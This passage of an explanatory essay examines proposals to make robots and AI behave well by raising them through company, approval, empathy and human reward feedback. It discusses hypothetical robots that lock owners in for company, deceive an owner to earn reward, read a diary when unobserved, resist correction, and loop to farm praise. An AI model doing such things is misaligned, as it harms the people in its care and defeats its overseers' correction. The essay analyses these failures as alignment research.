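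The neglected robot also behaves well at first. Harm now carries a penalty of 3 and scores about −20, while decent conduct without any company scores −2. But a designer who wants the robot to need company would set a threshold for company, say 4. Decent conduct alone then scores about −56, while harm still scores about −20, so harm is again the better option for the robot. This happens because the formula gives most weight to the larger shortfall. If the designer makes loneliness bad enough, the robot will accept a smaller harm to escape it.

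The formula also uses expected returns, which average over possible outcomes, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of 300 counts the same as a certain harm of 3. The designer of a machine that handles people would probably want the rare, severe harm to count for more.

A robot with a satiable need has to keep track of what it has already received, whatever formula the designer chooses. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) gives a small example. An agent first receives, by chance, 4 units of one good or 4 units of another, and then chooses 4 more of either. It can choose at random if only the total matters, but if it needs some of both, it should choose the good it didn't receive, so it has to know which one it did. As the title indicates, such an agent needs its reward signal after training as well. A robot that needs company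 would have to keep measuring it for as long as the robot was in somebody's home, and throughout that time it would have a reason to interfere with the measurement.

### Getting the signs of company some other way

People have long worried that a machine might interfere with the measurement. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building a desire for human happiness into very intelligent machines, which would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objected that a powerful enough machine might satisfy this desire by filling space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that such an intelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

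Yudkowsky answered that the machine wouldn't have to be fooled. Its designers would have trained it to tell smiling people from frowning ones, and nothing in that training distinguishes a happy person from a picture with the right features. The machine could understand exactly what its designers meant and still pursue what the training had rewarded. Yudkowsky's objection is about the machine's motive, so better recognition doesn't answer it.

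A household robot has limited power, but it could still get company by locking the front door, hiding the car keys or waking its owner at three in the morning. If only responses to its own acts count as company, a recording of voices won't satisfy it. A talking toy that answers whenever the robot speaks might satisfy it very well, and would be available even when the owner is at work.

If the robot's need for company can be satisfied, that limits how far it would go to meet it. Once it has had enough company, it can let its owner leave, and it has no reason to fill the house with talking toys. But it still has no reason to prefer people to a toy for the company it does need. Bonds could give it one by making the company of particular people matter to it, but they would also give it more reason to keep those people at home.

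### Bad company and demanding owners

Rolf and Crook accept that even a robot that accepts only real people as company may learn the wrong things from them. They mention Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They also mention the Stanford prison experiment, which critics have since attacked heavily. They reply that a robot with human-like autonomy may have "human-comparable flaws", at least until someone finds a complete set of ethical rules. They add that they are not arguing that anyone should build such machines.

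A robot that needs company could be easier to lead into harm than a person is. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, about a third of the participants refused to continue to the highest shock, although the man in charge kept insisting. They had other motives that outweighed their wish for his approval. A robot whose only social motive is to keep the company of whoever is in the room would have no such motives. A manufacturer could also copy what one robot had learned to thousands of others, which can't be done with a person who grew up in a violent gang.

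The need for company also gives power to whoever can withhold it. An owner could manipulate the robot without any technical skill by ignoring it until it does what he wants. If the robot has bonded with him, his disapproval may outweigh that of everyone else it meets. Even if nobody means harm, people who show their feelings loudly would influence the robot more than quiet people who feel just as strongly.

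One possible reply is that the wider society's disapproval should count for more than that of a single person in the room. But if the owner's approval weighs ten times as much as a stranger's, overruling him would take eleven neighbours who disapprove as strongly as he approves. That many are rarely present, so the robot would have to take account of people who aren't there.

### An imagined audience

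Some advocates of socialising AI therefore want a robot to have an imagined audience. It would judge each act by whether society at large would approve, not by the reaction it expected. It would do this even when alone in a house, or when its owner was urging it to do something cruel. The imagined audience would work like the wish to meet other people's expectations, the only motive on Andrighetto and colleagues' list that needs no onlookers. The audience would also disapprove if the robot fished for praise or silenced its critics.

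The proposal also allows fixed prohibitions, such as one on killing. A small child's mistakes are mostly harmless, but a robot strong enough to overturn a car can't be left to learn about violence by trial and error. Like the roadmap, the proposal is an argument, not an experiment, so we can only infer what such a robot would probably do.

Whether disapproval restrains the robot depends on how it learns what the audience thinks. Suppose it gains 3 each time it reads its owner's diary, but he catches it one time in ten, and his anger then makes it lose 10. If it learns the average reaction to diary-reading, including the times when nobody noticed, it expects to lose 1 each time and keeps reading. If it learns only from the times when he saw it, it expects to lose 10 and leaves the diary alone, even when he is out. This is equivalent to setting p, the chance of being caught, to 1 in the compliance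 inequality.

That would be a real improvement, and it requires little more than a reliable record of whether anyone was watching. It works less well for acts that nobody has witnessed. If no owner has caught a robot copying his letters, the robot has no reactions to learn from and has to guess from similar cases. It is more likely to guess well if it has learned something general about privacy than if it has learned only about diaries.

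The compensation problem remains as well, because imagined disapproval is one more number in the sum, and a large enough gain still outweighs it.

Designers also have to choose whose reactions the robot learns from. A robot that learns from one household will carry that household's faults wherever it goes. If it learns from a whole society, a single cruel owner has less influence, but the robot loses some of the local knowledge that made social learning attractive. For example, it would follow the average family's rule about bedroom doors even in a home with a different rule.

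The robot can't lock in or charm an imagined audience directly, as it could real people, but it can still influence that audience through the people whose reactions it learns from. If it flatters them and they enjoy it, the robot learns that people approve of flattery, and its imagined audience will approve too. To prevent this, the designers would have to teach the audience to object to something the real people liked, using some source other than those people's reactions.

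## What has to be built in before upbringing can work

Children learn from praise, scolding and company partly because of traits they are born with. A machine without those traits may learn something else from the same treatment, or nothing. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies human social drives, raises this objection to the popular suggestion that people could make a powerful AI safe by raising it in a loving family. He points out that people have occasionally raised wolves and chimpanzees this way from birth, and that someone was often badly injured. The livestock-guarding dogs that Dautenhahn took as her model do become gentle when raised among sheep, but they come from thousands of years of breeding.

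### How a pupil reacts to teaching

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same objection in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A newborn can do very little, but her brain already has a complicated structure that determines how she will react to teaching. Some children learn to be kind and others to be cruel, and human brains are disposed to both. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that a machine would not react to its upbringing this way unless its designers built it to. If they could design a machine that became kind when people treated it kindly, they could more easily design one that was kind however people treated it.

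That earlier argument fits a program that people write line by line, but a modern neural network is trained, and it can pick up reactions that no designer planned. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that imitating a trait is different from having it, and that an AI which imitates a drunk does not get drunk. For many norms, though, a good enough imitation would do. If a robot imitated an honest cashier in every situation, customers would always get the right change. But it might not keep doing so in situations unlike those it had learned from, such as a night alone with the till.

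Their historical example is the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, which they argue failed because culture cannot remake human nature. This supports only part of their case. It suggests that inborn drives can make an upbringing fail, but their worry about a machine is that it lacks the drives an upbringing works with. A machine without inborn greed might even be easier to make selfless than a person, if anything in it responded to the lessons.

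A machine may also be safe without human motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to the book, argues that alien motives make it harder to predict what a machine will do in a new case. It also argues that the good behaviour of current systems is somewhat reassuring, even if it comes from a mix of strange drives. How reassuring it is depends on whether that behaviour lasts as the systems become more capable.

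Byrnes accepts that childhood matters, since people who grow up in different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect damages children. But he expects a capable AI to keep learning after it leaves its teachers, much as young adults who move to a distant city drop habits that suited their parents' house. Its eventual desires would then depend mostly on its built-in drives and its environment. Its early years would matter more if it took an irreversible step soon afterwards, or altered itself so that its first desires could no longer change.

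He also thinks that raising a machine in a family may be too slow. If a machine could go through twenty years of experience in a week, a developer who insisted on thousands of hours with real people would fall behind competitors who did not.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks most people have a drive, which he calls Approval Reward, that machines will lack unless somebody builds it in. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he describes it as part of the brain's reward function, which also makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

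The drive is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Suppose Ben shows Zoe a drawing. If she seems pleased, Ben's brain produces a reward, and if she seems annoyed, it produces a penalty. Both are larger if Ben likes Zoe and thinks she is important. If he sees her as an enemy, her annoyance may not bother him at all.

So far, Ben has a reason to please Zoe only while she is there. But Byrnes thinks the brain's reward function also responds to thoughts. When Ben imagines Zoe looking at the drawing, he gets a weaker version of the same reward. He can do this easily and at any moment, so he gets into the habit of imagining how he looks to people he admires. Byrnes guesses that most people do this thousands of times a day, usually without noticing.

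Now suppose Ben's friends admire honesty, and he finds a wallet on an empty street. When he thinks of returning it, he also thinks of how his friends would see him, and he enjoys that at once. Byrnes takes this enjoyment to be pride. The thought of keeping the wallet is unpleasant just as quickly. In the compliance inequality, this unpleasantness is part of c, the internal penalty for a breach.

Even if Ben is certain that nobody will find out, the thought will still bother him. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the anxiety. But he claims this only for the short term and says the effect may be very small. A large enough sum in the wallet would outweigh it.

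A robot would probably turn out differently if its owner trained it with a reward button, secretly pressing it whenever he noticed the robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following rules, and to be willing to deceive its owner to achieve this. The reward depends on what the owner sees, so the robot loses no reward by breaking a rule when he doesn't see it. Ben can't escape his penalty by hiding what he does, although he may escape it by not thinking about it.

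The drive may also explain why children let other people change what they want. An agent that wants some result has a reason to resist such changes, because it is less likely to bring the result about if it stops wanting it. Byrnes thinks people mind such changes less because they want to have whatever desires their friends and idols would admire. If he is right, a machine without Approval Reward might treat its teachers' corrections as an obstacle, and upbringing would fail whatever they tried to teach.

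The theory is still speculative. Byrnes places the drive in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, but nobody has identified them. Some of the behaviour also has a simpler explanation in ordinary association and habit, which is how Heyes's Victorian child learns to stand up for adults. In a simple reward learner, though, that habit would fade once the smiles stopped for good. On Byrnes's account, the habit could last because the thought of approval keeps producing real reward.

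### Status and flattery

The same drive leads to plenty of bad behaviour. People who want approval take credit for other people's work, hide their mistakes and tell pleasant lies. They also care much more about some people's approval than others'. A thirteen-year-old copies seventeen-year-olds and ignores forty-year-olds, so parents' disapproval may have little effect on exactly the norms they care about. In a gang that admires cruelty, Approval Reward would make members proud of being cruel.

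A person can also avoid the penalty without behaving better, by ignoring a critic, deciding that she doesn't matter, or finding new friends who like what he does. Powerful people are especially free to do this. Byrnes thinks they surround themselves with flatterers partly because it feels good, and that their subordinates become flatterers partly because the approval of important people is so rewarding. A very capable AI with this drive would be in a similar position, because it could choose its company and the people around it might be eager to please it.

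Approval Reward is also better at explaining why people follow norms than why they enforce them. Scolding a liar earns approval only if onlookers already take scolding as a sign that the scolder values honesty, so the prospect of approval can't explain why anyone first scolded. Byrnes answers that people first got angry at others for ordinary reasons, such as wanting pizza when a sister wants sushi and there is only money for one dinner. Onlookers learned that people get angry at conduct they dislike, and people could then use anger to show which norms they valued. If this is right, a group of machines with Approval Reward but no anger might follow norms without ever enforcing them.

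Nobody yet knows how to build the drive into a machine. In reinforcement learning, the reward almost always depends on what the agent does and the results. To copy Approval Reward, a designer would need a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking. The designer would therefore have to recognise the thought of somebody's approval inside a network that learned its own way of representing people. Byrnes adds that an AI won't grow up with a human body, at human speed and in human society, so the same drive might develop differently in it.

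Byrnes treats language models separately, because they learn from human writing and behave to some extent as if they had the drive. He takes no position on whether this will last as they become more powerful. In a comment on the essay, he says he isn't presenting an AI with Approval Reward as a plan that would definitely work.

### Whether training matters more than design

Scott Viteri takes the opposite view in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that in a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and training procedure matter more than the hardware, architecture and learning algorithm. His main reason is that few kinds of mind work well, so the ones that do tend to resemble each other. For instance, accurate image classifiers tend to develop detectors for curves. He expects the values of competent minds to converge too, because values are made of concepts.

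Viteri imagines octopuses that invent the same kind of AI model people have. They would first need computers, chip factories and worldwide supply lines, which they could build only by cooperating on an enormous scale. He therefore expects that they would have reasonably human values by then.

Shared concepts are weak evidence of shared values, since a burglar and a locksmith both need to understand how locks work. Cooperation isn't enough either. Viteri admits that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well internally, and he leaves the link between cooperation and human values for later work. He also expects the pressure towards good values to come too late. A fast enough machine could destroy people before it needed to cooperate with anyone, and so might become "smart before it becomes wise". His convergence argument therefore gives people no protection when they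 would need it, which is why he thinks alignment researchers should try to be good parents.

In the discussion under Viteri's essay, Byrnes asks what kind of AI the family is supposed to be raising, and gives the example of one that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself day and night for ten years. This AI would learn only chess, even with the same loving mother as any child in the house.

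He makes a similar point about a model trained to predict what it will see and hear next. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but the model would say it when other people usually do. It would learn to ignore its own hunger signal, because that signal doesn't help it predict anything. Viteri suggests giving the model separate places for what it observes and what it does, then letting several models exchange useful information in what he calls the kindergarten phase. Models that were dishonest would be left out of the exchange. Byrnes objects that these models have already learned from a vast amount of internet text, which no child does before kindergarten.

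Byrnes then says that an AI with the same brain design as a human sociopath would grow up to be a sociopath, even if it had a human-like body, a loving family and a normal school. Viteri agrees, and weakens his claim to say that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence, but he doesn't say what that level is. Byrnes replies that some extremely competent people are cruel, such as William Shockley, a brilliant physicist who founded a company and treated everyone around him badly. If the level is above Shockley's, Viteri's weaker claim is of little use to anyone who needs the machine to be kind before it reaches that level.

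Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about terminology. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, including the rule that turns experience into a score. Byrnes counts that rule as the machine's nature, because it does the job that inborn drives do in a child. Either way, someone has to choose the rule before the upbringing starts, because the upbringing can't supply it.

### From pain to empathy

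In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019), the roboticist Minoru Asada of Osaka University proposes that engineers first give a robot a nervous system for pain. The robot would then learn to feel pain at the sight of others in pain, and this shared feeling would develop into empathy and compassion. A simple form of morality would emerge from that, and the robot could eventually become a moral agent to whom people might owe moral treatment in return.

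Only the first step has new hardware behind it. Asada's group built a soft touch sensor from four flat coils and a small disc containing iron particles, set in silicone rubber. A touch moves the disc, which changes the electrical properties of the coils, and the sensor uses these changes to measure force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a sharper signal than a finger rub, so the two are easy to distinguish.

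A robot that can tell a blow from a rub is still far from feeling pain. In people, one set of nerve pathways registers where a pain is and how strong it is, and another makes it unpleasant and gives the person a reason to stop it. Asada wants to build both, and lists the connection between them among the problems still to solve. Kuehn and Haddadin had already given a robot a pain reflex that made it pull away from harm. Asada notes that their aim was safety and that they did not consider whether the robot might care about anyone else's pain.

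For the next step, he draws on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. A computer model by Nagai and colleagues suggests how a robot might acquire something similar. At first the robot's vision is too blurred to tell its own movements from other people's, so it links both to its own motor commands. It learns to tell them apart as its vision sharpens, but the early links remain, so seeing someone else move still activates its own motor system.

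Asada hopes the same can happen with feelings. The robot would see someone in a painful situation, recall a similar pain of its own, and do whatever relieved that pain. He cites a brain-imaging study by Singer and colleagues, in which people who watched a loved one in pain showed activity in the regions that make pain unpleasant but not in those that locate it.

Zishang Yue (2022) objects in *The Making of Imago Hominis* that Asada offers no empirical evidence for his first two claims, that a robot with such a nervous system would feel pain and that it would become aware of pain in others. Asada calls the generation of moral behaviour "a story of fantasy" for now. His group later connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robotic child's head that can signal emotions with its face. The Science News article *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* still describes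 robots that feel pain or empathy as far off.

Even if all of the steps worked, the robot might not help. Somebody who suffers when they see another person suffer can help or leave the room. Byrnes suspects that leaving becomes more attractive as the shared pain gets worse, just as a walker may pick up one piece of litter but will avoid a corner of the park where someone has emptied a dumpster. Empathy could also lead a robot to stop a nurse from giving an injection. Many norms have nothing to do with pain. An owner who never finds out that the robot has read his diary doesn't suffer, so empathy gives the robot no reason to leave it closed, but Approval Reward might.

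### Active inference and prosocial goals

*A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots* (Hamburg, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes building concern for others into a robot as a goal. The framework follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who described a thinking system at three levels: what it is trying to do, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. The robot would have prosocial goals such as helping and sharing. Its procedure would be active inference, and its machinery would be brain-like chips in a body that learns by exploring. People would raise it in stages, starting with simple social behaviour that prepares it for more complex behaviour.

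Their case for prosocial goals rests on the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves. On this view, early people preferred less aggressive partners, and the friendlier groups that resulted made language and teaching possible. In this sense, a good robot is "a domesticated robot". But domestication works by selection over many generations, which changes what the young are born with. If the hypothesis is right, it is a reason for designers to take care over what they build in, but it offers little guidance on how to raise the robot afterwards.

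Active inference comes from a theory of the brain. The agent has a probabilistic model of the world and constantly compares its predictions with what it observes. The mismatch is called surprise. Exact surprise is hard to compute, so the agent uses free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. It can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. Someone who expects a quiet house and hears a noise can conclude that the cat is up, or can close the window.

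Preferences enter the model as if they were expectations. A person "expects" to be warm, so cold surprises her and she puts on a coat. An agent that compares possible actions gives each a score, the expected free energy, and picks the lowest. For two possible observations, the score is

G = −[P₁ ln C₁ + P₂ ln C₂] − I

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two observations if the agent takes the action, and C₁ and C₂ are the probabilities its preferences assign to them. I is the amount the agent expects to learn, so the agent favours actions that satisfy its curiosity.

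Hamburg and colleagues consider it an advantage that the designer doesn't have to define a reward. But someone still has to define the agent's preferences, and the researchers accept that this remains a key challenge for active inference. The procedure works equally well for any preferences, including a preference for hearing others cry.

### Rat pups that huddle and comfort

Hamburg and colleagues tested part of the framework on simulated rats. Young rats huddle together for warmth, and researchers think this prepares them for social behaviour as adults. The simulated agent can huddle in its first stage and comfort others in its second. A signal representing heat production in its body fat moves it from the first stage to the second. The signal starts at 1 and declines over time, with some random variation. The agent observes only whether the signal is above or below 0.5, and infers its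 stage from that.

The programme starts by dividing the pups between two huddles. At each step it picks a pup at random, and the agent either joins that pup's huddle or stays where it is. (The published formula for the chance of joining, 1/(1 − e^(−T)), gives more than 1 for any positive T, so it is presumably a misprint for 1/(1 + e^(−T)).) The agent then chooses whether to make contact with its neighbours. Contact strengthens its association with their huddle, and lack of contact weakens it. By the end of the stage, the agent usually has a strong association with one of the two huddles, although some runs were too short for this to happen.

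In the second stage the pups are adults, and each is either comfortable or uncomfortable. At every step the programme picks one at random to make uncomfortable and one at random for the agent to observe. The agent hears a cry or a squeak, which it treats as a sign of sadness or happiness that is right 70 per cent of the time. It can then help the first group, the second or neither. The more strongly the agent associated with a huddle in the first stage, the more it prefers to hear happy squeaks from that huddle's members.

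Hamburg and colleagues ran 100 trials of 400 steps each. Agents that had huddled comforted members of their own huddle more, and that huddle spent a larger share of its time in comfort. When the researchers removed the preferences that came from huddling, the agents divided their comforting equally between the two groups. The paper shows these shares only in graphs, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

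The agents were willing to help before they had learned anything. In their built-in model, a group they help will be happy with a probability of 0.9. If they help nobody, both groups will be sad with a probability of 0.9, even if they were happy a moment ago. From these figures one can work out why the agent helps. After helping a group, it expects a squeak from it with a probability of

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

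and after doing nothing, with a probability of only 0.34. Suppose it prefers squeaks to cries by 0.8 to 0.2. The expected learning is the same in both cases and can be left out. Helping then scores 0.69 and doing nothing scores 1.14, so the agent helps. Hamburg and colleagues say as much when they call the agent "altruistic by default".

In its first stage, the agent learned to favour its own group, while the agent without this upbringing treated everybody alike. This partiality would be a problem in a care home if a robot comforted the residents it had met first and neglected the others, though a parent might be pleased to see a child favour its family.

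One clear advantage of the simulation over the other proposals is that the strength of association is a number anyone can read, and it explains why the agent prefers one group. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, but in the simulation the teacher can inspect it. It is unclear whether this would still be possible in an agent with millions of such numbers.

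The experiment used no real robot or brain-like chip, and no person raised the agent. The agent had no rule to learn and nobody to approve or disapprove of its actions, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to social pressure. More importantly, the agent gave up nothing by helping and had no way to hurt anyone, so g in the compliance inequality was zero throughout.

The formula gives some idea of what might happen if harm paid. Suppose the agent is hungry and can take food from another rat, which will then certainly cry. If it leaves the food, the other rat will squeak. The agent still prefers squeaks to cries by 0.8 to 0.2, and it prefers being full to being hungry by 0.99 to 0.01. If the two preferences are independent, their scores add up:

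| | Own hunger | Other rat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the food | 0.01 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Leaves the food | 4.61 | 0.22 | 4.83 |

The agent chooses the option with the lower total, so it takes the food. It would leave the food only if its preferences gave crying a probability below 0.01, the probability they give its own hunger. Rolf, Crook and Steil found the same compensation problem in a robot with a need for company. A prosocial goal does not protect against this problem unless the designer makes that goal outweigh everything the agent might want for itself.

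Like the robot that needs company, a more capable agent might find another way to get the signs it seeks, such as moving out of earshot of the crying. The simulated agent couldn't do this because it could only comfort one group, comfort the other or do nothing.

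## Robots taught by praise and scolding

The simulated rats had no teacher, so bad teaching could not affect them. In other experiments, researchers have asked people to train a learning program with rewards and punishments, usually by clicking buttons while an animated figure tries different actions. The tasks are errands such as finding the way to a house, and none involves a moral norm. But the experiments show what people mean when they praise, scold or stay silent, and a standard reinforcement learning program misinterprets much of this feedback.

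### Praise for something still to come

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. Sophie started by trying random actions, such as picking up the flour. The teachers could give a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, and could attach it to a particular object. The researchers told them that a reward attached to an object was feedback on what Sophie had just done with it.

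Nearly all of them nevertheless rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it yet, so the reward must have been a hint to pick it up. A standard learning algorithm can't use this hint because it treats the reward as feedback on what Sophie just did. If she has just put the eggs down in the wrong place, rewarding the bowl reinforces that mistake.

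Thomaz and Breazeal then changed Sophie so that people could guide its next action as well as judge its last one. In a second study, this version learned significantly better on several measures. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal add in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how Sophie learned, and that some may have used rewards to encourage it. When a later version had a separate button for encouragement, teachers used rewards less for that purpose. If a teacher rewards a mistake to be encouraging, as they might praise a child for trying, a machine that learns from rewards learns to repeat the mistake.

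### What silence means

People often don't respond to what a learner does. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had volunteers teach an animated dog to chase away rats. In 125 of 227 sessions, the teacher usually rewarded correct moves and didn't respond to wrong ones. In 93, the teacher usually responded to both. The teacher mostly punished wrong moves and didn't respond to correct ones in only six sessions, and rarely responded to either in the other three.

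Many of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where trainers commonly reward without punishing. Among paid online participants who taught the same dog, the teacher both rewarded and punished in 151 of 178 sessions. How common each approach is therefore depends heavily on who is teaching, and a robot can't know in advance what an owner's silence means.

Loftin and colleagues describe a teacher with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action she thinks is right, and with probability μ₋ after one she thinks is wrong. The chances of silence are then

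after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A teacher who mostly praises, with μ₊ at 0.1, μ₋ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05, is silent after 14 per cent of right actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones. If the learner starts out 50 per cent confident that an action is right, her silence should lower that confidence to 14 per cent. If the teacher mostly scolds instead, and the two silence rates are reversed, her silence should raise it to 86 per cent.

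One of their programs works out which sort of teacher it has. It looks at cases where her explicit responses have already settled what the right action is. If she tends to say nothing when it gets these wrong, her silence elsewhere probably means "wrong" too. Loftin and colleagues tested this program with simulated teachers who each had one of 192 possible behaviours in mind, and compared it with programs that made a fixed assumption about silence. These are the average numbers of steps before each program identified the right behaviour:

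| How the program treats silence | Teacher mostly praises | Teacher mostly scolds |
|---|---|---|
| Works out what it means | 69 | 76 |
| Assumes the correct meaning from the start | 65 | 51 |
| Ignores it | 153 | 191 |
| Assumes the opposite meaning | Usually failed | Usually failed |

Tests with real people gave a similar result. The program that worked out the meaning of silence learned the whole rat-chasing task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the one that ignored silence. In an earlier study with other volunteers, even the program that ignored silence succeeded in 53 per cent of sessions, while two programs that averaged the feedback as numbers succeeded in 17 and 19 per cent.

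However, the model assumes that the teacher sees everything the learner does. Suppose a household mostly scolds, and its robot has correctly learned that silence means approval. The robot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that reading its owner's diary is allowed, and it reads the diary while he is out. He says nothing, because he doesn't know. By the formula above, the robot's confidence that this is allowed rises to 41 per cent after the first reading, 81 per cent after the second and 96 per cent after the third. A designer can prevent this by having the robot learn nothing from silence when nobody is watching, but the robot then needs to know whether anyone is watching. Loftin and colleagues mention that it isn't always clear whether a person is teaching or just looking on.

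### A loop of praise

A teacher who responds to every single step can also mislead a learner. Suppose she wants a robot to walk to a door five steps away. She gives it +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back, and the lesson ends when it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the door earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9.

A step forward and a step back together earn 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The robot can repeat the pair for ever, with each repetition counting for 0.99² as much as the one before, and this earns

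0.505 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4.

So a learner that maximises its return never reaches the goal. This is the compensation problem again, because many small rewards add up to more than the one achievement the teacher cares about. A household robot praised for every toy it puts in the box might tip the box out whenever it is full, so that it can earn the praise again.

Making the robot value future rewards less doesn't necessarily help. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would walk to the last spot before the door and then pace back and forth, because pacing there is worth about 2.1 and arriving only 1. With the factor at 0.99, the teacher could break the loop by raising the penalty for a step back to 1 or giving a reward of 25 for arriving, but she would first have to understand what had gone wrong.

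Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that people create such loops almost without exception. In their first experiment, 39 participants judged the steps of cartoon dogs that had to cross a grid of nine squares to reach a house, following a path and staying out of a garden. Each trial showed one step by a different dog, and participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

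The researchers also asked the 39 teachers what they thought a dog would prefer. For example, 25 thought a dog would rather be scolded twice and then praised twice than get nothing. Going by these answers, 36 had set up at least one loop that a dog would enjoy repeating. When Ho and colleagues calculated the best course for a reward-maximising dog with a discount factor of 0.99, the dog ended up in a loop for 38 of the 39 teachers.

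Fifteen people rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so their dogs could have earned treats by walking up and down it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the rest. In a further experiment with 80 people, those who could only use shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits created such loops of repeated reward as often as those who could only use words.

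Teachers cut back their rewards somewhat once a dog knew the way. When a dog improved over several days and then walked round a loop, the responses of 37 teachers to the loop still added up to +0.67 on average, where a treat counts as 1. In another group, whose dog had first had seven perfect days in a row, the average was 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. But these teachers still gave about 0.43 for each right step on the way, so other loops may still have earned a positive total.

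The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used programs that learned from the teacher as they went along. Four of the programs maximised reward, while the other two treated each response as evidence about what the teacher wanted. People taught every program to stay on the path, but only the two that treated responses as evidence learned reliably to go into the house. The other four stayed outside collecting rewards on the path, and their teachers didn't reduce the rewards in response. The pattern was the same when the pupil was a cartoon four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

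All six reward-maximising programs learned the task from a simulated teacher who rewarded only arrival and punished missteps, so the task itself was not too hard for them. With human teachers, though, the programs that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task worse, because they found the loops sooner. This suggests that a more capable robot may not be easier to bring up.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Parents who give a child sweets for using the toilet expect him to learn that using the toilet is right, rather than that it is a good way to get sweets. Ho and colleagues relate this to research by the psychologist Edward Deci and others, who found that rewards reduce people's interest in a task when they feel controlling, while praise for doing it well can increase that interest. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*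 reports experiments that support the same conclusion. People expected a punishment that carried a clear message but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that left him worse off.

The loops alone don't prove this conclusion. Ho and colleagues mention that people who understand reinforcement learning often create them by mistake. A teacher who meant to set up incentives might not see why the dog was pacing, and carry on as before. But a learner that adds up its rewards will end up doing the same thing whether the teacher was sending a message or miscalculated the rewards.

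### Ways out of the loop

One repair is to change the rewards so that they cancel around any loop. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to do this in 1999. The designer gives every position a score, and the reward for a step is

γ × (score of the new position) − (score of the old position).

If the score is the number of steps covered, from 0 at the start to 5 at the door, and γ is 0.99, the first step forward earns 0.99 and the step back earns −1. The step back comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.99 and the robot has gained nothing. Walking to the door earns about 4.75. No loop along the way produces a net gain, because the robot loses whatever reward it received for getting closer when it moves back.

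This works if the teacher has a fixed score for every position and always takes back what she gave, but real teachers don't do this. In the first experiment with the dogs, one six-step loop earned an average of +1.20 before discounting. The method therefore suits a programmer who writes the rewards in advance better than a parent who reacts to what she sees.

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, keeps the teacher's responses the same but changes how the robot uses them. The robot learns a function H(s, a) from her past responses, which predicts how she will judge action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards. In the example of the door, it predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it goes forward every time and arrives. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings also start by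 training a model to predict people's judgements.

TAMER relies on the teacher to consider where each step leads before giving feedback. If she rewards every step onto the path, as 16 of the 39 dog teachers did, TAMER predicts the same reward for going forward and going back, and the robot may wander. Ho and colleagues point out that a learner that ignores future rewards also generalises less well. It learns which steps the teacher liked but not that she wanted it in the house, so it may not find another route if somebody blocks the path.

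TAMER has an unintended advantage for teaching norms. The program that Loftin and colleagues modelled on it ignores silence, so a robot that learned this way would judge reading its owner's diary only by the times it was caught. The advantage disappears if the robot's description of a situation includes whether the owner is at home and the robot learns to predict different feedback for an empty house.

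TAMER also assumes that a teacher's judgment of an action stays the same over time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this is false. A teacher's response to an action depends on the learner's policy, its current way of choosing what to do. Teachers may praise a mediocre action by a clumsy learner and punish the same action once the learner can do better. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the 2017 researchers showed people good, average and poor performances and recorded how the feedback changed.

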